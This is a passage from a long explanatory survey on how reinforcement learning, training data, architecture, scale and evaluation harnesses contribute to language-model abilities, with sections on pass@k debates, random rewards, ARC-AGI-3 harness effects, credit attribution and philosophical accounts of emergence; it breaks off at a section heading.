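*DeepSeek-R1* (2025), from the Chinese company DeepSeek, describes the case that made people ask what reinforcement learning adds. The company trained a base model with 671 billion parameters for 10,400 steps. At each step, the model wrote 16 solutions to each of 32 questions. It saw no worked solutions, and was rewarded only for a correct final answer and for marking off its reasoning from that answer. The resulting model, DeepSeek-R1-Zero, got 77.9 per cent right on AIME 2024, a mathematics competition for strong American school students, up from 15.6 per cent at the start of training. Its solutions grew much longer, and it increasingly checked its own steps and tried other approaches, although neither habit earned a reward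 directly.

How much a model can learn from reinforcement learning depends on how often the starting model already succeeds. Each solution's weight in the update is its reward minus the average for a group of solutions to the same problem, divided by the group's standard deviation. If 4 of 16 solutions are correct, each correct one gets a weight of 1.73 and each wrong one −0.58. If all 16 are wrong, the model learns nothing from their answers. A model that solves a problem 1 per cent of the time will produce at least one correct solution in 15 per cent of such groups. If it succeeds once in 10,000 attempts, that falls to 0.16 per cent.

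DeepSeek's researchers attribute much of the result to pretraining. The base model was trained on a lot of mathematics and code, including written-out reasoning and some answers by OpenAI's models. It could therefore already write plausible solutions, and reinforcement learning selected the good ones.

### Could the base model already solve these problems?

Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, investigated this by giving base models many more attempts. They used a measure called pass@k, the chance that at least one of *k* sampled solutions is correct. If each attempt succeeds independently with probability *p*,

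pass@k = 1 − (1 − p)ᵏ

If a model solves a problem 1 per cent of the time, its pass@1 on that problem is 0.01, but its pass@256 is about 0.92. Researchers don't know the true success rate, so they estimate pass@*k* by drawing at least *k* samples, counting the correct ones, and calculating what share of all possible sets of *k* samples would include at least one correct answer.

Training can raise pass@1 and lower pass@256 at the same time, as in this invented example with two problems:

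| | Success rate on A | Success rate on B | Average pass@1 | Average pass@256 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 10% | 1% | 5.5% | 96% |
| After training | 90% | 0% | 45% | 50% |

Yue and colleagues found that models trained with reinforcement learning solved more problems than their base models when given few attempts at each, but that the base models caught up or overtook them when given many. This held in mathematics, programming and questions about images. In one experiment they trained a 7-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model on 2,000 olympiad-level problems. After 450 steps, the share of those problems solved in a single attempt (pass@1) had risen from 9.9 to 42.5 per cent, while the share solved at least once in 256 attempts (pass@256) had fallen from 67.2 to 64.3 per cent. On AIME 2024, the base model solved 23 of the 30 problems at least once, and a trained version solved 19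 of those 23 and no others. In a sample of programming problems, a trained model solved 20, of which the model it started from had solved 19.

The team concludes that this kind of training helps a model find solutions the base model could already reach. The base model also gave high probability to the trained model's solutions, although the researchers checked this on only two problems. By contrast, training a small model on a stronger model's solutions raised pass@k at every value of *k*.

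### Lucky guesses and short training runs

When *k* is large, a model can reach the right answer by guessing. AIME answers are whole numbers from 0 to 999, so 1,024 random guesses would include the right one 64 per cent of the time. Yue's team therefore checked the solutions to the hardest problems by hand. For five of six AIME problems, excluding one unclear case, the base model had reached the answer by valid reasoning at least once. The programming results showed the same pattern, and programs that must pass many tests are nearly impossible to guess.

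*Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards Implicitly Incentivizes Correct Reasoning in Base LLMs* (Wen, Liu and colleagues, 2025) argues that the main flaw in pass@k is that it counts correct guesses. Wen and colleagues therefore counted a solution only if both the reasoning and the answer were correct. Another language model judged the reasoning, and the researchers checked its reliability by hand. By this measure, a 32-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model trained with reinforcement learning outperformed the original model at every *k* up to 1,024.

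Wen and colleagues also explain how rewarding correct answers can improve reasoning. Suppose valid reasoning gives the right answer 90 per cent of the time, flawed reasoning does so 10 per cent of the time, and a fifth of the model's solutions use valid reasoning. The average reward is then 0.26. Solutions with valid reasoning earn 0.64 more than this on average and those with flawed reasoning earn 0.16 less, so training favours valid reasoning even though the reward depends only on the answer. But the argument applies only if the model already reasons validly some of the time. It explains why valid reasoning becomes more common, which Yue's team does not dispute. *Outcome Rewards Do Not Guarantee Verifiable or Causally Important Reasoning* (2026) adds that a model trained this way may write reasoning that is hard to check or has little influence on its answer.

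Other critics suspect that the training runs were too short. According to Wen and colleagues, the researchers who ran ProRL, a 2025 experiment with prolonged reinforcement learning, thought that earlier runs had covered a single subject and ended before the models had explored much. The ProRL team reported new patterns of reasoning but also acknowledged a loss in pass@k. Wen's team also cites a model that stayed ahead of its base model at up to 1,024 attempts, most clearly on recent programming problems.

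In *RL Grokking Recipe* (2025), models learned to write programs that simulate motion, a task they had almost never managed before. After training, they could also handle harder variants and combine skills they had learned separately. They still scored near zero on problems that needed a different kind of solution, such as those involving perfectly periodic motion.

### Learning to combine known skills

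Some researchers invent functions and teach them to a model so they can be sure what it could already do. *From Reasoning Traces to Reusable Modules* (2026) uses 24 operations on strings of letters from a 2025 study by Yuan and colleagues. For example, if *g* repeats the last letter and *f* reverses the string, then *f*(*g*(cat)) is "ttac". The prompt gives only the functions' names and the string, so the model has to know what each function does. The test combinations do not occur in training.

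*Select and Improve* (2026) reports that Yuan's team found reinforcement learning can teach a model to combine functions it already knows. The paper's own results were less favourable, in experiments on chains of small algebra problems where each problem needs the previous answer. Reinforcement learning greatly improved accuracy on chains of three to five problems if the models had first seen worked examples of two-problem chains. Without those examples it brought no improvement, although the models could solve each problem separately.

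*Compositional Self-Improvement* (2026) reports something similar for chains of four string functions. Reinforcement learning alone never reached 3 per cent accuracy. Training on worked examples of combinations brought accuracy to about 40 per cent, and reinforcement learning then raised it to about 50, with half as many training tokens in total. Reinforcement learning alone may have failed because a model that almost never gets a chain right almost never earns a reward. The studies may disagree because their starting models differed in how often they got a combination right by chance.

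The choice of training problems also matters. In *OMEGA* (2025), models that had mastered two mathematical skills separately usually failed on problems that needed both. *Composition-RL* (2026) joined problems in pairs, so that the second needed the answer to the first. A 4-billion-parameter model trained on these pairs solved 69.4 per cent of problems linked in threes, compared with 40.3 per cent for a model trained on separate problems. According to *Compositional Reasoning in Language Models under Reinforcement Learning Post-Training* (2026), training on combined tasks also improves the single skills, but training on single skills may not be enough to teach a model to combine them.

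*How Does RL Post-training Induce Skill Composition?* (Park, Kaur and Arora, 2025) studied models playing Countdown, a game in which players combine given numbers using arithmetic to reach a target. After reinforcement learning, the models could solve problems with more numbers than in training and used arrangements of operations they had not practised. They learned balanced solutions such as (3 + 5) × (7 − 2) = 40 before deeply nested ones, and continued to struggle when the nesting was on the right, as in 3 + (5 × (7 − 2)) = 28.

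*New Skills or Sharper Primitives?* (2026) argues that improving at individual steps can be enough to give a model a new ability. Suppose a problem takes ten steps and a model gets each one right 30 per cent of the time, independently of the others. It will solve the whole problem about once in 170,000 attempts, and its pass@256 is 0.15 per cent. If training on shorter problems raises the success rate per step to 90 per cent, the model will solve the long problem 35 per cent of the time.

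Whether this ability is new depends on how many attempts the base model is allowed. A language model gives every text some probability above zero, so with unlimited attempts the base model could produce any solution, and training could never add one. Yue and colleagues acknowledge that even random tokens would eventually spell out a correct proof, and they consider only practical numbers of attempts. By that standard, the ten-step ability is new, although the base model could already do every step. Their experiments show that training often fails to produce such gains, but they do not show that it never can.

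### Rewards from a coin toss

If reinforcement learning mostly brings out what a model can already do, the rewards may not need to contain much information. *Checking the Checkers* (2026) reviews experiments with random rewards, which contain none. These rewards raised Qwen2.5-Math-7B's score on MATH-500, a set of competition problems, by 21.4 points, compared with 29.1 points for correct rewards. Llama and OLMo 2 models gained little or got worse. The Qwen model's gains also largely disappeared on AIME 2025, a competition held after the model's release.

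One explanation is that the Qwen model had memorised the test. Given the first 60 per cent of each MATH-500 problem, it could complete 54.6 per cent of them, while Llama 3.1 8B completed 3.8 per cent. *Spurious Rewards Paradox* (2026) suggests that training with random rewards switches the model to retrieving stored answers. Another explanation is that clipping, which limits how far one update can change a token's probability, may favour habits the model already has, such as reasoning in computer code. A third is that stronger models write fewer wrong solutions that could be rewarded by chance. *Exploration vs Exploitation* (2025) also points out that the Qwen model's scores depend heavily on how it is prompted for the answer, so an unusual prompt can make the starting score misleadingly low.

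In *Probe with Participation Trophies*, Mao, Yu and colleagues (2026) found that random rewards improved performance on newly generated arithmetic problems, an improvement that memorised answers can't fully explain. They compared two checkpoints of a 7-billion-parameter OLMo 2 model, one from the end of general pretraining and one from 5 billion tokens into the next stage, which uses more curated and task-focused text. Both learned from the same stored solutions with the same random rewards, in 16 runs each. When the earlier checkpoint had written the solutions, it gained 0.6 points on average and the later one gained 4.5. The later checkpoint's best run went from 13.5 to 80 per cent.

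The rewards contain no information about which answers are correct, but choosing the best of 16 runs by test score does use that information, so the best run's result calls for caution. The average gains avoid this problem and are much smaller.

Mao's team also replaced the questions with random tokens. When the prompt still included an instruction to solve a mathematics problem and show the reasoning, the best run rose from 20.5 to 68.5 per cent on real problems. Without the instruction, no run got above 23 per cent. The random rewards seem to have strengthened a way of answering that the model had already learned and that the instruction brings out.

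Pretraining also affects how much a model can gain from reinforcement learning with correct rewards. Two of the team's checkpoints each scored 3.5 per cent before reinforcement learning. With correct rewards, the best run from one reached 8.5 per cent and the best from the other reached 55 per cent. A model's test score before reinforcement learning can be a poor guide to how well it will do afterwards.

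### More computation at use

A model's results can also improve without any change to its parameters. When DeepSeek let R1-Zero answer each AIME question several times and took the most common answer, its accuracy rose from 77.9 to 86.7 per cent. This kind of vote, unlike pass@k, can be taken without knowing the right answer. If the model gives the right answer 40 per cent of the time and no wrong answer more than 10 per cent of the time, a vote will usually find the right one. But if a single wrong answer comes up half the time, sampling more answers makes the result worse.

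Longer reasoning gives a model more computation for one answer and lets it write down intermediate results. *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*, from the non-profit ARC Prize, reports one model's scores at different levels of reasoning effort. The ARC-AGI-3 test consists of small games in which the player has to discover both the rules and the goal. The score compares the number of actions the player needs with a human baseline. In the standard setup, GPT-6 Astra scored 38.6 per cent at medium effort and 62.7 per cent at the maximum. More reasoning did not always help, since the model scored 35.2 per cent with reasoning switched off and only 17.5 per cent at low effort.

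Tools add a different kind of ability. ARC Prize also tested GPT-6 Astra in a setup where it could run its own code. For a maze game with guards, the model wrote separate programs to find routes, handle combat and predict the guards' patrols. ARC Prize describes such results as the "combined performance of the model and its tools". Small models also benefit from tools. The team that won the first milestone prize in ARC Prize's 2026 competition used a small open model that played the games by writing and running Python.

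### One model, two scores

In November 2026, OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra scored 100 per cent on ARC-AGI-3, according to ARC Prize's table of results, but only in a setup adapted to OpenAI's models (Faisal, 2026, *ARC Prize 2026*). In the standard setup, it scored 70.3 per cent, an ARC Prize figure that the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz quoted that month.

The setups differ in their *harness*, the software around a model that controls which tools it can use and what it can see from earlier steps. With the standard harness, the model carries forward only the notes it writes. The adapted harness keeps the model's reasoning from one action to the next and summarises the older parts of a long game.

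*How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) describes how OpenAI had found in July how much this matters. The official harness discarded the model's reasoning after every action and deleted the oldest messages once the record passed 175,000 characters. GPT-5.6 Sol, an earlier model, therefore had to work out each game afresh at every move. Keeping the reasoning and summarising old messages raised its score on the public games from 13.3 to 38.3 per cent, while it produced about a sixth as much output. The extra points did not come from spending more on computation, since GPT-6 Astra's best run in the adapted setup, at 99.9 per cent, also cost less than its best run in the standard one (about $19,000 compared with $26,000).

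ARC Prize publishes both scores because the standard harness compares models under the same conditions, while the adapted harness tests how well a model works with the features its developer built for it. ARC Prize also cited the need for equal conditions when it replied to OpenAI in July, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3*. The headline of The Next Web's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* overstates the harness's role. GPT-5.6 Sol had much the same two features and still reached only 38.3 per cent on the public games, so a high score took both a strong model and a suitable harness.

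### Where the recipe stops

Reinforcement learning only partly fits the idea of a recipe fixed before training. Developers choose the problems and the checker in advance, but the model writes the solutions it learns from during training. The recipe and the random seed still determine those solutions, and therefore the final parameters.

GPT-6.2 Astra can score 70 or 100 per cent with the same parameters, so the parameters do not determine which score it gets. One can reply that an ability is conditional, in the way that salt is soluble even while it is dry. On this view, the parameters fix how the model would respond in every possible harness, and a test shows only one of those responses.

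This reply is consistent with the claim that the recipe determines the model's abilities, but it makes the list of abilities open-ended. People keep inventing harnesses after training has ended, and a model that can run code adds tools of its own. A search engine can supply facts that were not in the training data. Anyone predicting the model's abilities from the recipe would also have to predict the software that people will build around the model.

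The effect of a harness also depends on how the model was trained. OpenAI trains its models with their earlier reasoning kept in the conversation, so a harness that deletes that reasoning puts them in a situation unlike their training. The training procedure can therefore help explain why one harness suits a model better than another, but only if we also know what each harness does.

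## Can an ability be credited to the data, the architecture or the scale?

When researchers test two models in the same harness, any difference in scores beyond chance comes from how developers trained the models. To find out which part of the training caused it, researchers change one part and keep the rest the same.

### Same loss, different data

In *LLMs on the Line*, Mayilvahanan, Wiedemer and colleagues (2025) studied what affects a language model's performance on test questions when its loss on ordinary text stays the same. They trained models with about 420 million parameters in two architectures, Llama (a transformer) and Mamba (a state space model). Each model learned from one of three text collections: C4 and The Pile, which are broad, and FineWeb-Edu, a selection of educational web pages. The team also varied the tokenizer, the model's size and settings such as the learning rate.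 Together with published models, this gave them more than 6,000 checkpoints.

For each checkpoint, they measured the loss on ordinary text and the loss on the correct answers to test questions. Checkpoints from one recipe lay close to a curve of the form

test loss ≈ K(text loss − E₁)ᵏ + E₂

where E₁ and E₂ are the lowest losses that models trained on that collection could reach, and *K* and *k* are fitted constants. Changing the model's size or the training settings left the curve where it was, and changing the architecture or tokenizer usually moved it only slightly. Changing the training text moved it a long way, as these models show after about 8 billion tokens of training:

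| Training text | Architecture | Average loss on ordinary text | Average loss on test answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| FineWeb-Edu | Llama | 3.58 | 4.04 |
| FineWeb-Edu | Mamba | 3.63 | 3.88 |
| C4 | Llama | 3.58 | 4.78 |
| C4 | Mamba | 3.61 | 4.75 |
| The Pile | Llama | 3.41 | 4.68 |
| The Pile | Mamba | 3.41 | 4.70 |

The Llama models trained on FineWeb-Edu and on C4 have the same loss on ordinary text, but their test losses differ by 0.74. Switching between Llama and Mamba changes the test loss by at most 0.16. More than four fifths of the 0.74 difference comes from one test, MMLU, probably because educational pages resemble exam material. The C4 model did slightly better on HellaSwag and on PIQA, a test of everyday physical knowledge, so the best training data depends on the ability.

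The team's models were small, and a lower loss on the right answer doesn't always mean more right answers. Some of the models never beat chance on ARC Challenge, although their loss on it followed the curve. The result also doesn't cover how much compute a model needs to reach a given loss. Mayilvahanan and colleagues therefore advise developers to choose the architecture for its efficiency.

### Architectures that make a difference

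Llama and Mamba both suit text, but an architecture that suits its data badly can make a large difference even at the same training accuracy. In Zhang's experiments, the small Inception network and the network with one hidden layer both learned all the training photographs, but the Inception network did far better on new ones. Chan's transformers learned from examples in a sequence, but recurrent networks failed to do so. Mayilvahanan's team writes that other architectures would be unlikely to change its result. That claim may hold for language models now in use but not for networks in general.

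*On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues, 2025) measures the architecture's contribution in terms of compute by comparing transformers with LSTMs, the recurrent networks that were standard for language before 2017. If an LSTM needs ten times as much compute as a transformer to reach the same loss, the transformer's *compute-equivalent gain* is 10. The gain was 7.9 at an easy loss target and 29 at a harder one.

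The gain grows because the loss falls at different rates. Suppose that the part of the loss that training can remove is aC^(−α) for a transformer trained with compute *C*, and bC^(−β) for an LSTM. Setting the two losses equal and solving for the LSTM's compute gives

gain = (b/a)^(1/β) × C^(α/β − 1)

With invented exponents of 0.10 for the transformer and 0.08 for the LSTM, the transformer's gain is proportional to C^0.25, so 10,000 times as much compute makes the gain ten times as large.

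Most later changes to the transformer, such as new ways of representing positions, gave gains of less than a factor of 2, and their combined benefit was about the same at every size tested. So the benefit of these changes can perhaps be stated without specifying a scale, unlike that of the transformer itself.

Gundlach and colleagues extended their curves to the compute budgets of 2023 and estimated a total gain of 3,360-fold since 2012. On a logarithmic scale, 88 per cent of this came from the transformer and the better balance of parameters and text that Hoffmann's team introduced with Chinchilla, both of which help more at larger scale. At small scale, Gundlach and colleagues could account for a gain of less than 100-fold. But their largest transformer had 29 million parameters, so the figure for 2023 depends on a very long extrapolation. More careful tuning might also have improved the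 LSTMs.

### How fast do methods improve?

Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, estimated the yearly rate of progress from published test results. They combined 38 benchmarks into one ability score, *S*, for each of 179 models, and related it to training compute, *F*:

S = k ln F + b

Here *k* is the benefit of more compute, and *b* is the quality of everything else in the recipe. Among leading models, *b* rose by 0.297 a year. With *k* = 0.168, the compute a developer needed to reach the same score fell each year by a factor of e^(0.297/0.168), or about 6.

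That figure is very uncertain. The value of *k* is an average over three families of Llama models, and using each family's own value gives central estimates from 4 to 20. Allowing for statistical error widens the range to between 1 and 50. The formula also assumes that better methods help equally at every scale, which the comparison with LSTMs contradicts. Ho and colleagues say they had too little data to test this assumption.

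People usually call this sixfold gain "algorithmic progress", but *b* also includes better training data. To separate the effects of data and algorithms, Patel and Han (2026), in *Pretraining progress is mostly coming from data*, trained small models using combinations of model designs and training settings from 2019 to 2025 and text collections from the same years. They scored the models on ten fairly easy tests. Newer text gave a compute-equivalent gain of 12.0, and newer designs and settings gave 3.7.

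Patel and Han warn against concluding that work on models mattered less. Much of it made large training runs possible by keeping them stable and within memory, a benefit that small experiments can't measure. Careful selection of text may also matter less for a large model, which has room to learn from poorer text too.

### Compute as a source of better methods

Anthropic's chief science officer, Jared Kaplan, gave the company's view in a December 2026 post, *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*. He wrote that algorithmic progress had dominated recent growth in capabilities, and that compute was still perhaps the most important resource for AI research. A Chinese news article on the post, 机器之心's *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026), adds that most Claude models released that year took fewer than 10²⁶ operations each to train.

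Both statements can be true because laboratories also use compute outside the final training run, to test new methods, produce artificial training data and run reinforcement learning. *Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models* (Barnett, 2025) catalogued 36 improvements to pretraining and found that, among those that took significant resources to develop, the compute required doubled each year. Some of the apparent contribution of algorithms therefore comes indirectly from compute.

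A dispute about Anthropic's research shows how much one cause's share of the credit can depend on whether another is counted separately. METR, an independent evaluation group, estimated that AI caused 80 per cent of the past year's acceleration in the company's research. In *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, Tadepalli (2026) argues that when a company's researchers become more productive, it has a reason to buy more compute for their experiments. Counting that compute separately reduces AI's share to less than half.

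Post-training makes it even harder to credit an ability to the data, the architecture or the scale. According to 机器之心, Claude 3.5, 3.6 and 3.7 Sonnet have almost the same pretraining loss in Kaplan's figures, 0.279, but score 130, 132.9 and 140.5 on an index that combines many tests. Kaplan uses such cases to show that pretraining loss misses the gains from reinforcement learning. These cases also limit what Mayilvahanan's curves can predict, since the curves describe models before any post-training.

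### When credit can't be divided

Even with perfect measurements, there may be no correct way to divide the credit. Suppose that a developer changes both the architecture and the data, and a test score rises from 0 to 80. The table gives three ways in which the two changes might work together:

| Recipe | Effects add up | Both needed | Either is enough |
|---|---|---|---|
| Old architecture, old data | 0 | 0 | 0 |
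| New architecture, old data | 20 | 0 | 80 |
| Old architecture, new data | 60 | 0 | 80 |
| New architecture, new data | 80 | 80 | 80 |

If the effects are additive, the new architecture adds 20 points with either dataset, and the new data add 60 with either architecture. It then makes sense to credit a quarter of the gain to the architecture and three quarters to the data.

If an 80-point gain needs both the new architecture and the new data, undoing either change loses all 80 points. Each change then seems responsible for 100 per cent of the gain, and the shares add up to 200 per cent. If either change is enough on its own, undoing only one loses nothing, so each seems responsible for none of the gain.

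One could instead add the changes one at a time, but if the ability needs both the new data and the new architecture, whichever is added last gets all the credit. The Shapley value, a method from game theory, averages the credit over every possible order, so each change gets half. This is a convention for sharing credit fairly, and the shares depend on how one counts the changes. If the new data consist of books and computer code, and the ability needs both, one can count three changes instead of two. The architecture's share then falls from a half to a third, although the model is the same.

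In Chan's experiments, the ability to use new labels depended almost entirely on having both a transformer and the right kind of training data, so it would be meaningless to say that the ability was 60 per cent due to the data.

Scale and algorithms can interact in the same way. Davidson (2026), in *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?*, gives an example with invented numbers. A company trains a model with 10²⁵ operations in 2025, and another with better algorithms and 3 × 10²⁵ operations in 2026. Matching the new model with the old algorithms would take 10²⁶ operations, so the whole improvement is worth a tenfold increase in compute. If one counts the extra compute first, it contributes a factor of 3 and the algorithms contribute 3.3. But at the 2025 budget the new algorithms are worth only a factor of 2.5, so counting them first leaves a factor of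 4 for the extra compute. On a logarithmic scale, the algorithms' share is 52 per cent if compute is counted first and 40 per cent if the algorithms are.

Experiments are needed to show how strongly real ingredients interact. Patel and Han found that the separate effects of training text and model design, added together, accounted for 88 per cent of the variation in their scores. It is therefore reasonable to divide the credit between the two for average results on easy tests, though an average could hide an individual ability that needs both. Gundlach's team found a stronger interaction among changes to the model. Multiplying the gains from each change alone predicted a 21.7-fold improvement, but all the changes together gave only a 7.9-fold one.

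The credit given to an architecture or to data also depends on what the models are compared with. Gundlach and colleagues consider a series of increasingly large mixture-of-experts transformers, in which each token passes through only part of the network. The efficiency of these models grows by 63 per cent a year relative to LSTMs, but stays at a constant factor of 2 relative to ordinary transformers. Similarly, if all the models in a comparison learned from the same text, the data would explain none of the differences between them, however much every model depended on that text.

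Researchers can still ask what a particular change would do. The question "Would this model still have the ability if we had trained it on C4?" has a definite answer for a given recipe and seed, or a definite probability if the seed is not fixed. Problems arise only when researchers try to turn many such answers into percentages of credit.

### Do different models represent the world alike?

The small difference between Llama and Mamba might mean that both learn much the same thing from the same text. Mayilvahanan's team raised this possibility but did not compare the models' internal vectors.

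In 2024, Minyoung Huh and colleagues made a bolder proposal, the *Platonic Representation Hypothesis*. It holds that as models improve, their internal representations become more alike, even when they differ in architecture and training data, or when one processes pictures and another text. The proposed reason is that the representations all approach the statistical structure of the same world. *Brain-Language Model Alignment* (2025) describes the main test as checking whether two models place the same items close together.

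For example, an image model could process 1,000 photographs and a language model could process their captions. For each photograph, researchers find the ten other photographs with the closest vectors in the image model, and the ten other captions with the closest vectors to its caption in the language model. If four of those ten captions belong to the ten photographs, the overlap is 40 per cent, compared with about 1 per cent by chance.

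However, similarity scores can also rise because larger models have more layers to compare. Researchers often compare every layer of one model with every layer of another and keep the best match. Two models with 12 layers each offer 144 comparisons, and two with 48 layers offer 2,304, so larger models have more chances of a high score. Gröger and colleagues therefore corrected the scores in *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (2026). *What Converges in the Platonic Representation Hypothesis?* (2026) explains that they randomly rearranged the data to estimate how much similarity would arise by chance.

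After this correction, measures of overall similarity mostly stopped rising with model size, while the overlap between nearest neighbours continued to rise. Two models can share nearest neighbours even when their distances differ. If one model places three items at 0, 1 and 10 on a line and another places them at 0, 1 and 3, every item has the same nearest neighbour in both, but the third item is much farther from the others in the first model. Gröger's team concluded that models are becoming more alike in which items they place close together, but not in how far apart they place them.

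Shi, Han and colleagues (2026) reply in *From Plato to Aristotle* that the correction itself may have removed the trend in overall similarity, because of how it treats the best match over layers. They consider agreement on the overall arrangement an open question.

Some of the similarity comes from the architecture. *Convergence Without Understanding* (2026) reports that language models with random parameters were more alike than trained ones, scoring 0.864 compared with 0.612 on CKA, a measure of overall similarity. The paper attributes the similarity that remains after training to shared architecture and shared patterns in the text. But Gröger's team found CKA misleading without correction, so this result is weak evidence against agreement between models on nearest neighbours.

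*Representation Alignment Rests on Linear Structure* (2026) calls the evidence for convergence overwhelming, but adds that researchers disagree about what the models converge to. *The Concept of Representation in ML* (2026) suggests that some of the apparent convergence may come from accidental correlations. The narrow claim about nearest neighbours has the best support.

If that agreement does come from the world, part of the explanation for a model's abilities lies outside any particular dataset. Dogs look more like wolves than like lorries, and people also write about dogs and wolves in more similar ways, so photographs and text can both teach a model to place dogs near wolves. Different datasets would then work like the changes in the table's last column. Removing one would make little difference as long as another reflected the same regularity, and an experiment that removed only one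 would wrongly suggest that the data hardly mattered.

Models may also agree because developers train them on many of the same web pages. Comparing models whose training data have no documents in common would help separate these explanations, though people who write about the same things may still describe them in similar ways because of shared convention rather than because of the things themselves.

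## In what sense is a trained model more than its ingredients?

Even when nobody can separate what the data, the architecture and the scale each contribute to an ability, all the ingredients together might still explain it completely. Calling the ability "emergent" seems to deny this, but whether it does depends on which of several older meanings of the word is intended.

In *More Is Different* (1972), Anderson accepted that the same basic laws govern all ordinary matter, but rejected the idea that anyone who knew those laws could work out everything else from them. Physicists knew all the laws needed to explain superconductivity, the loss of electrical resistance in some very cold materials, 30 years before they explained it.

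He also showed how a change of scale can produce a new property while the laws stay the same. An ammonia molecule is a small pyramid that turns inside out about 30 billion times a second. Hydrogen phosphide, which is twice as heavy, does so at a tenth of that rate. Sugar molecules obey the same quantum mechanics, but those made by living things never turn inside out, so each keeps its left- or right-handed form.

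Anderson was writing about what scientists can work out in practice. Philosophers also ask what an ideal calculator could work out, and they use the answer to distinguish weak from strong emergence.

### Weak emergence

In *Weak Emergence*, Bedau (1997) calls a large-scale state of a system weakly emergent if one can derive it from the rules for the system's parts and the external conditions, but only by simulation, which means applying the rules step by step until the state appears.

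Bedau's main example is the Game of Life, which takes place on a grid of living and dead cells. At each step, a dead cell comes alive if exactly three of its eight neighbours are alive, and a living cell survives if two or three are. We can tell without running the game that a square of four living cells never changes, because each living cell has three living neighbours and no dead cell has more than two. But a five-cell pattern called the R pentomino spreads across the grid, throws off small moving patterns called gliders, and settles down only after 1,103 steps. Bedau knew of no way to find that number except to run the game. If there is no other way, even an imaginary being with unlimited knowledge and speed would have to go through the steps.

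Training has the same form. Gradient descent is the rule, and the data and starting parameters are the external conditions. In very simple cases, such as the linear model with one training example, simple algebra gives the end point without running the training. Nobody has found such a shortcut for the abilities of a large language model, or proved that none exists. Bedau admits that he has no such proof for the R pentomino either.

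Forecasts from smaller models don't settle whether a trained model is more than its ingredients, because they rely on other training runs. Bedau describes a similar case in the Game of Life. By running many random starting patterns, we can measure how often they soon produce a glider and so estimate the probability that the next one will. The chance that a network with a random seed will learn to add long numbers is the same kind of law, a probability measured from many runs.

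*Strengthening Weak Emergence* reports an objection that the definition of weak emergence concerns our knowledge rather than the world. Bedau had already replied that the definition depends on whether a shorter derivation exists, even if nobody has found it. So if someone discovered a formula for when models learn arithmetic, that ability would turn out never to have been weakly emergent.

### Strong emergence

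Chalmers (2002), in *Varieties of Emergence*, calls a phenomenon strongly emergent if nobody could deduce it from the lower-level facts even in principle. He believes consciousness is the only clear case. He argues that a colour-blind scientist who knew every physical fact about brains could not deduce what it is like to see red. In his view, brain states would still determine conscious states, but only because of additional laws of nature. For this reason, the philosopher Jessica Wilson (2024), in *Precis of Metaphysical Emergence*, treats weak emergence as compatible with the view that everything is physical, and strong emergence as incompatible with it.

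No experiment on the abilities of AI models requires strong emergence. The code, the data, the seed and the exact behaviour of the hardware determine the parameters. The parameters, the prompt and the random numbers used to pick tokens then determine the output. Someone with enough time could repeat every calculation on paper and get the same model with the same test score, without any extra law.

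Kim (2024), in *What Is Emerging in Artificial Intelligence Systems?*, also concludes that neural networks are only weakly emergent. Kim adds that repeating a run may be impossible in practice if the random numbers come from physical noise. The conclusion still holds, because Bedau counts such accidents among the external conditions, and a record of the noise would be enough to derive the result. Chalmers lists neural networks among the systems whose high-level behaviour follows from low-level facts. His argument might apply to a model's conscious experiences, if it had any, but not to its test scores, which are facts about outputs.

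*A deductive argument for strong emergence based on the Halting Problem* (Murialdo, Cespedes and Cifuentes) starts from the theorem that no program can determine, for every possible program, whether that program will ever stop. But a training run has a set number of steps, so the theorem doesn't prevent anyone from working out the run's result by carrying out those steps. A question about everything a model might do with unlimited time and tools could run into this limit, as could the same question about ordinary software.

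### A simpler description that still predicts

Weak emergence is common, and Bedau accepts that most examples are uninteresting. *Large Language Models and Emergence* (Krakauer, Krakauer and Mitchell, 2025) sets a more demanding standard, requiring a new description of the system that uses far fewer quantities and still predicts what it will do. For example, an engineer can predict how water flows through a pipe from quantities such as pressure, without following a single molecule.

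By this standard, the sudden improvement with scale in the 2022 definition is neither necessary nor sufficient for emergence. Fluids have a simpler description whether or not anything happens abruptly. A program may fail every test until its author adds the last loop, and then pass them all without gaining a simpler description.

Krakauer and colleagues also distinguish two ways complex behaviour can arise. In *knowledge-out* systems, such as fluids, it comes from simple interactions among many nearly identical parts. *Knowledge-in* systems, such as brains, economies and language models, absorb structure from complex surroundings. Training adjusts each parameter individually, so a model's complex behaviour may just reflect the complexity of its data. In the extreme case, a model would have a separate mechanism for every regularity in its training text. It could do well on tests without any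 simpler internal description, so test scores alone cannot establish emergence in a knowledge-in system.

Chalmers drew a similar distinction in a 1990 note. He was reluctant to call a business program's computations emergent because programmers had built in the complexity, whereas neural networks combine simple units in simple ways. The contrast is less clear for a modern language model, because its units are simple but training has set the strength of each of its billions of connections.

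Researchers found a representation of the board inside Othello-GPT, a transformer trained only on sequences of legal moves in the board game Othello. This representation could be the kind of compact description that the definition requires. Krakauer and colleagues consider the evidence incomplete, because a later study described the representation as a large "bag of heuristics" and there was only weak evidence that the network used it. The network that adds numbers by rotation is a stronger case, because its method is compact and experiments confirmed that the network uses it.

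Even a model that met this standard would have only an emergent *capability*. Krakauer and colleagues reserve the term emergent *intelligence* for the ability to solve a broad range of problems with a few compact, easily adapted ideas. A calculator has many efficient methods for arithmetic but cannot adapt any of them to a new purpose. Physicists, by contrast, use the inverse square law for gravity, electric charge and sound with small changes.

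Krakauer, Krakauer and Mitchell wrote in 2025 that language models had at best shown emergent capability. They thought that nobody had shown a model reorganising itself after an instruction, as people do when one sentence replaces long training by trial and error. The experiments on task vectors come close, but they use a few examples instead of an instruction. Under the three researchers' definition, solving a famous open problem would not by itself count as intelligence. One would also need to know whether the model had used a few adaptable ideas or many specialised ones.

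### Do the two sides disagree about facts?

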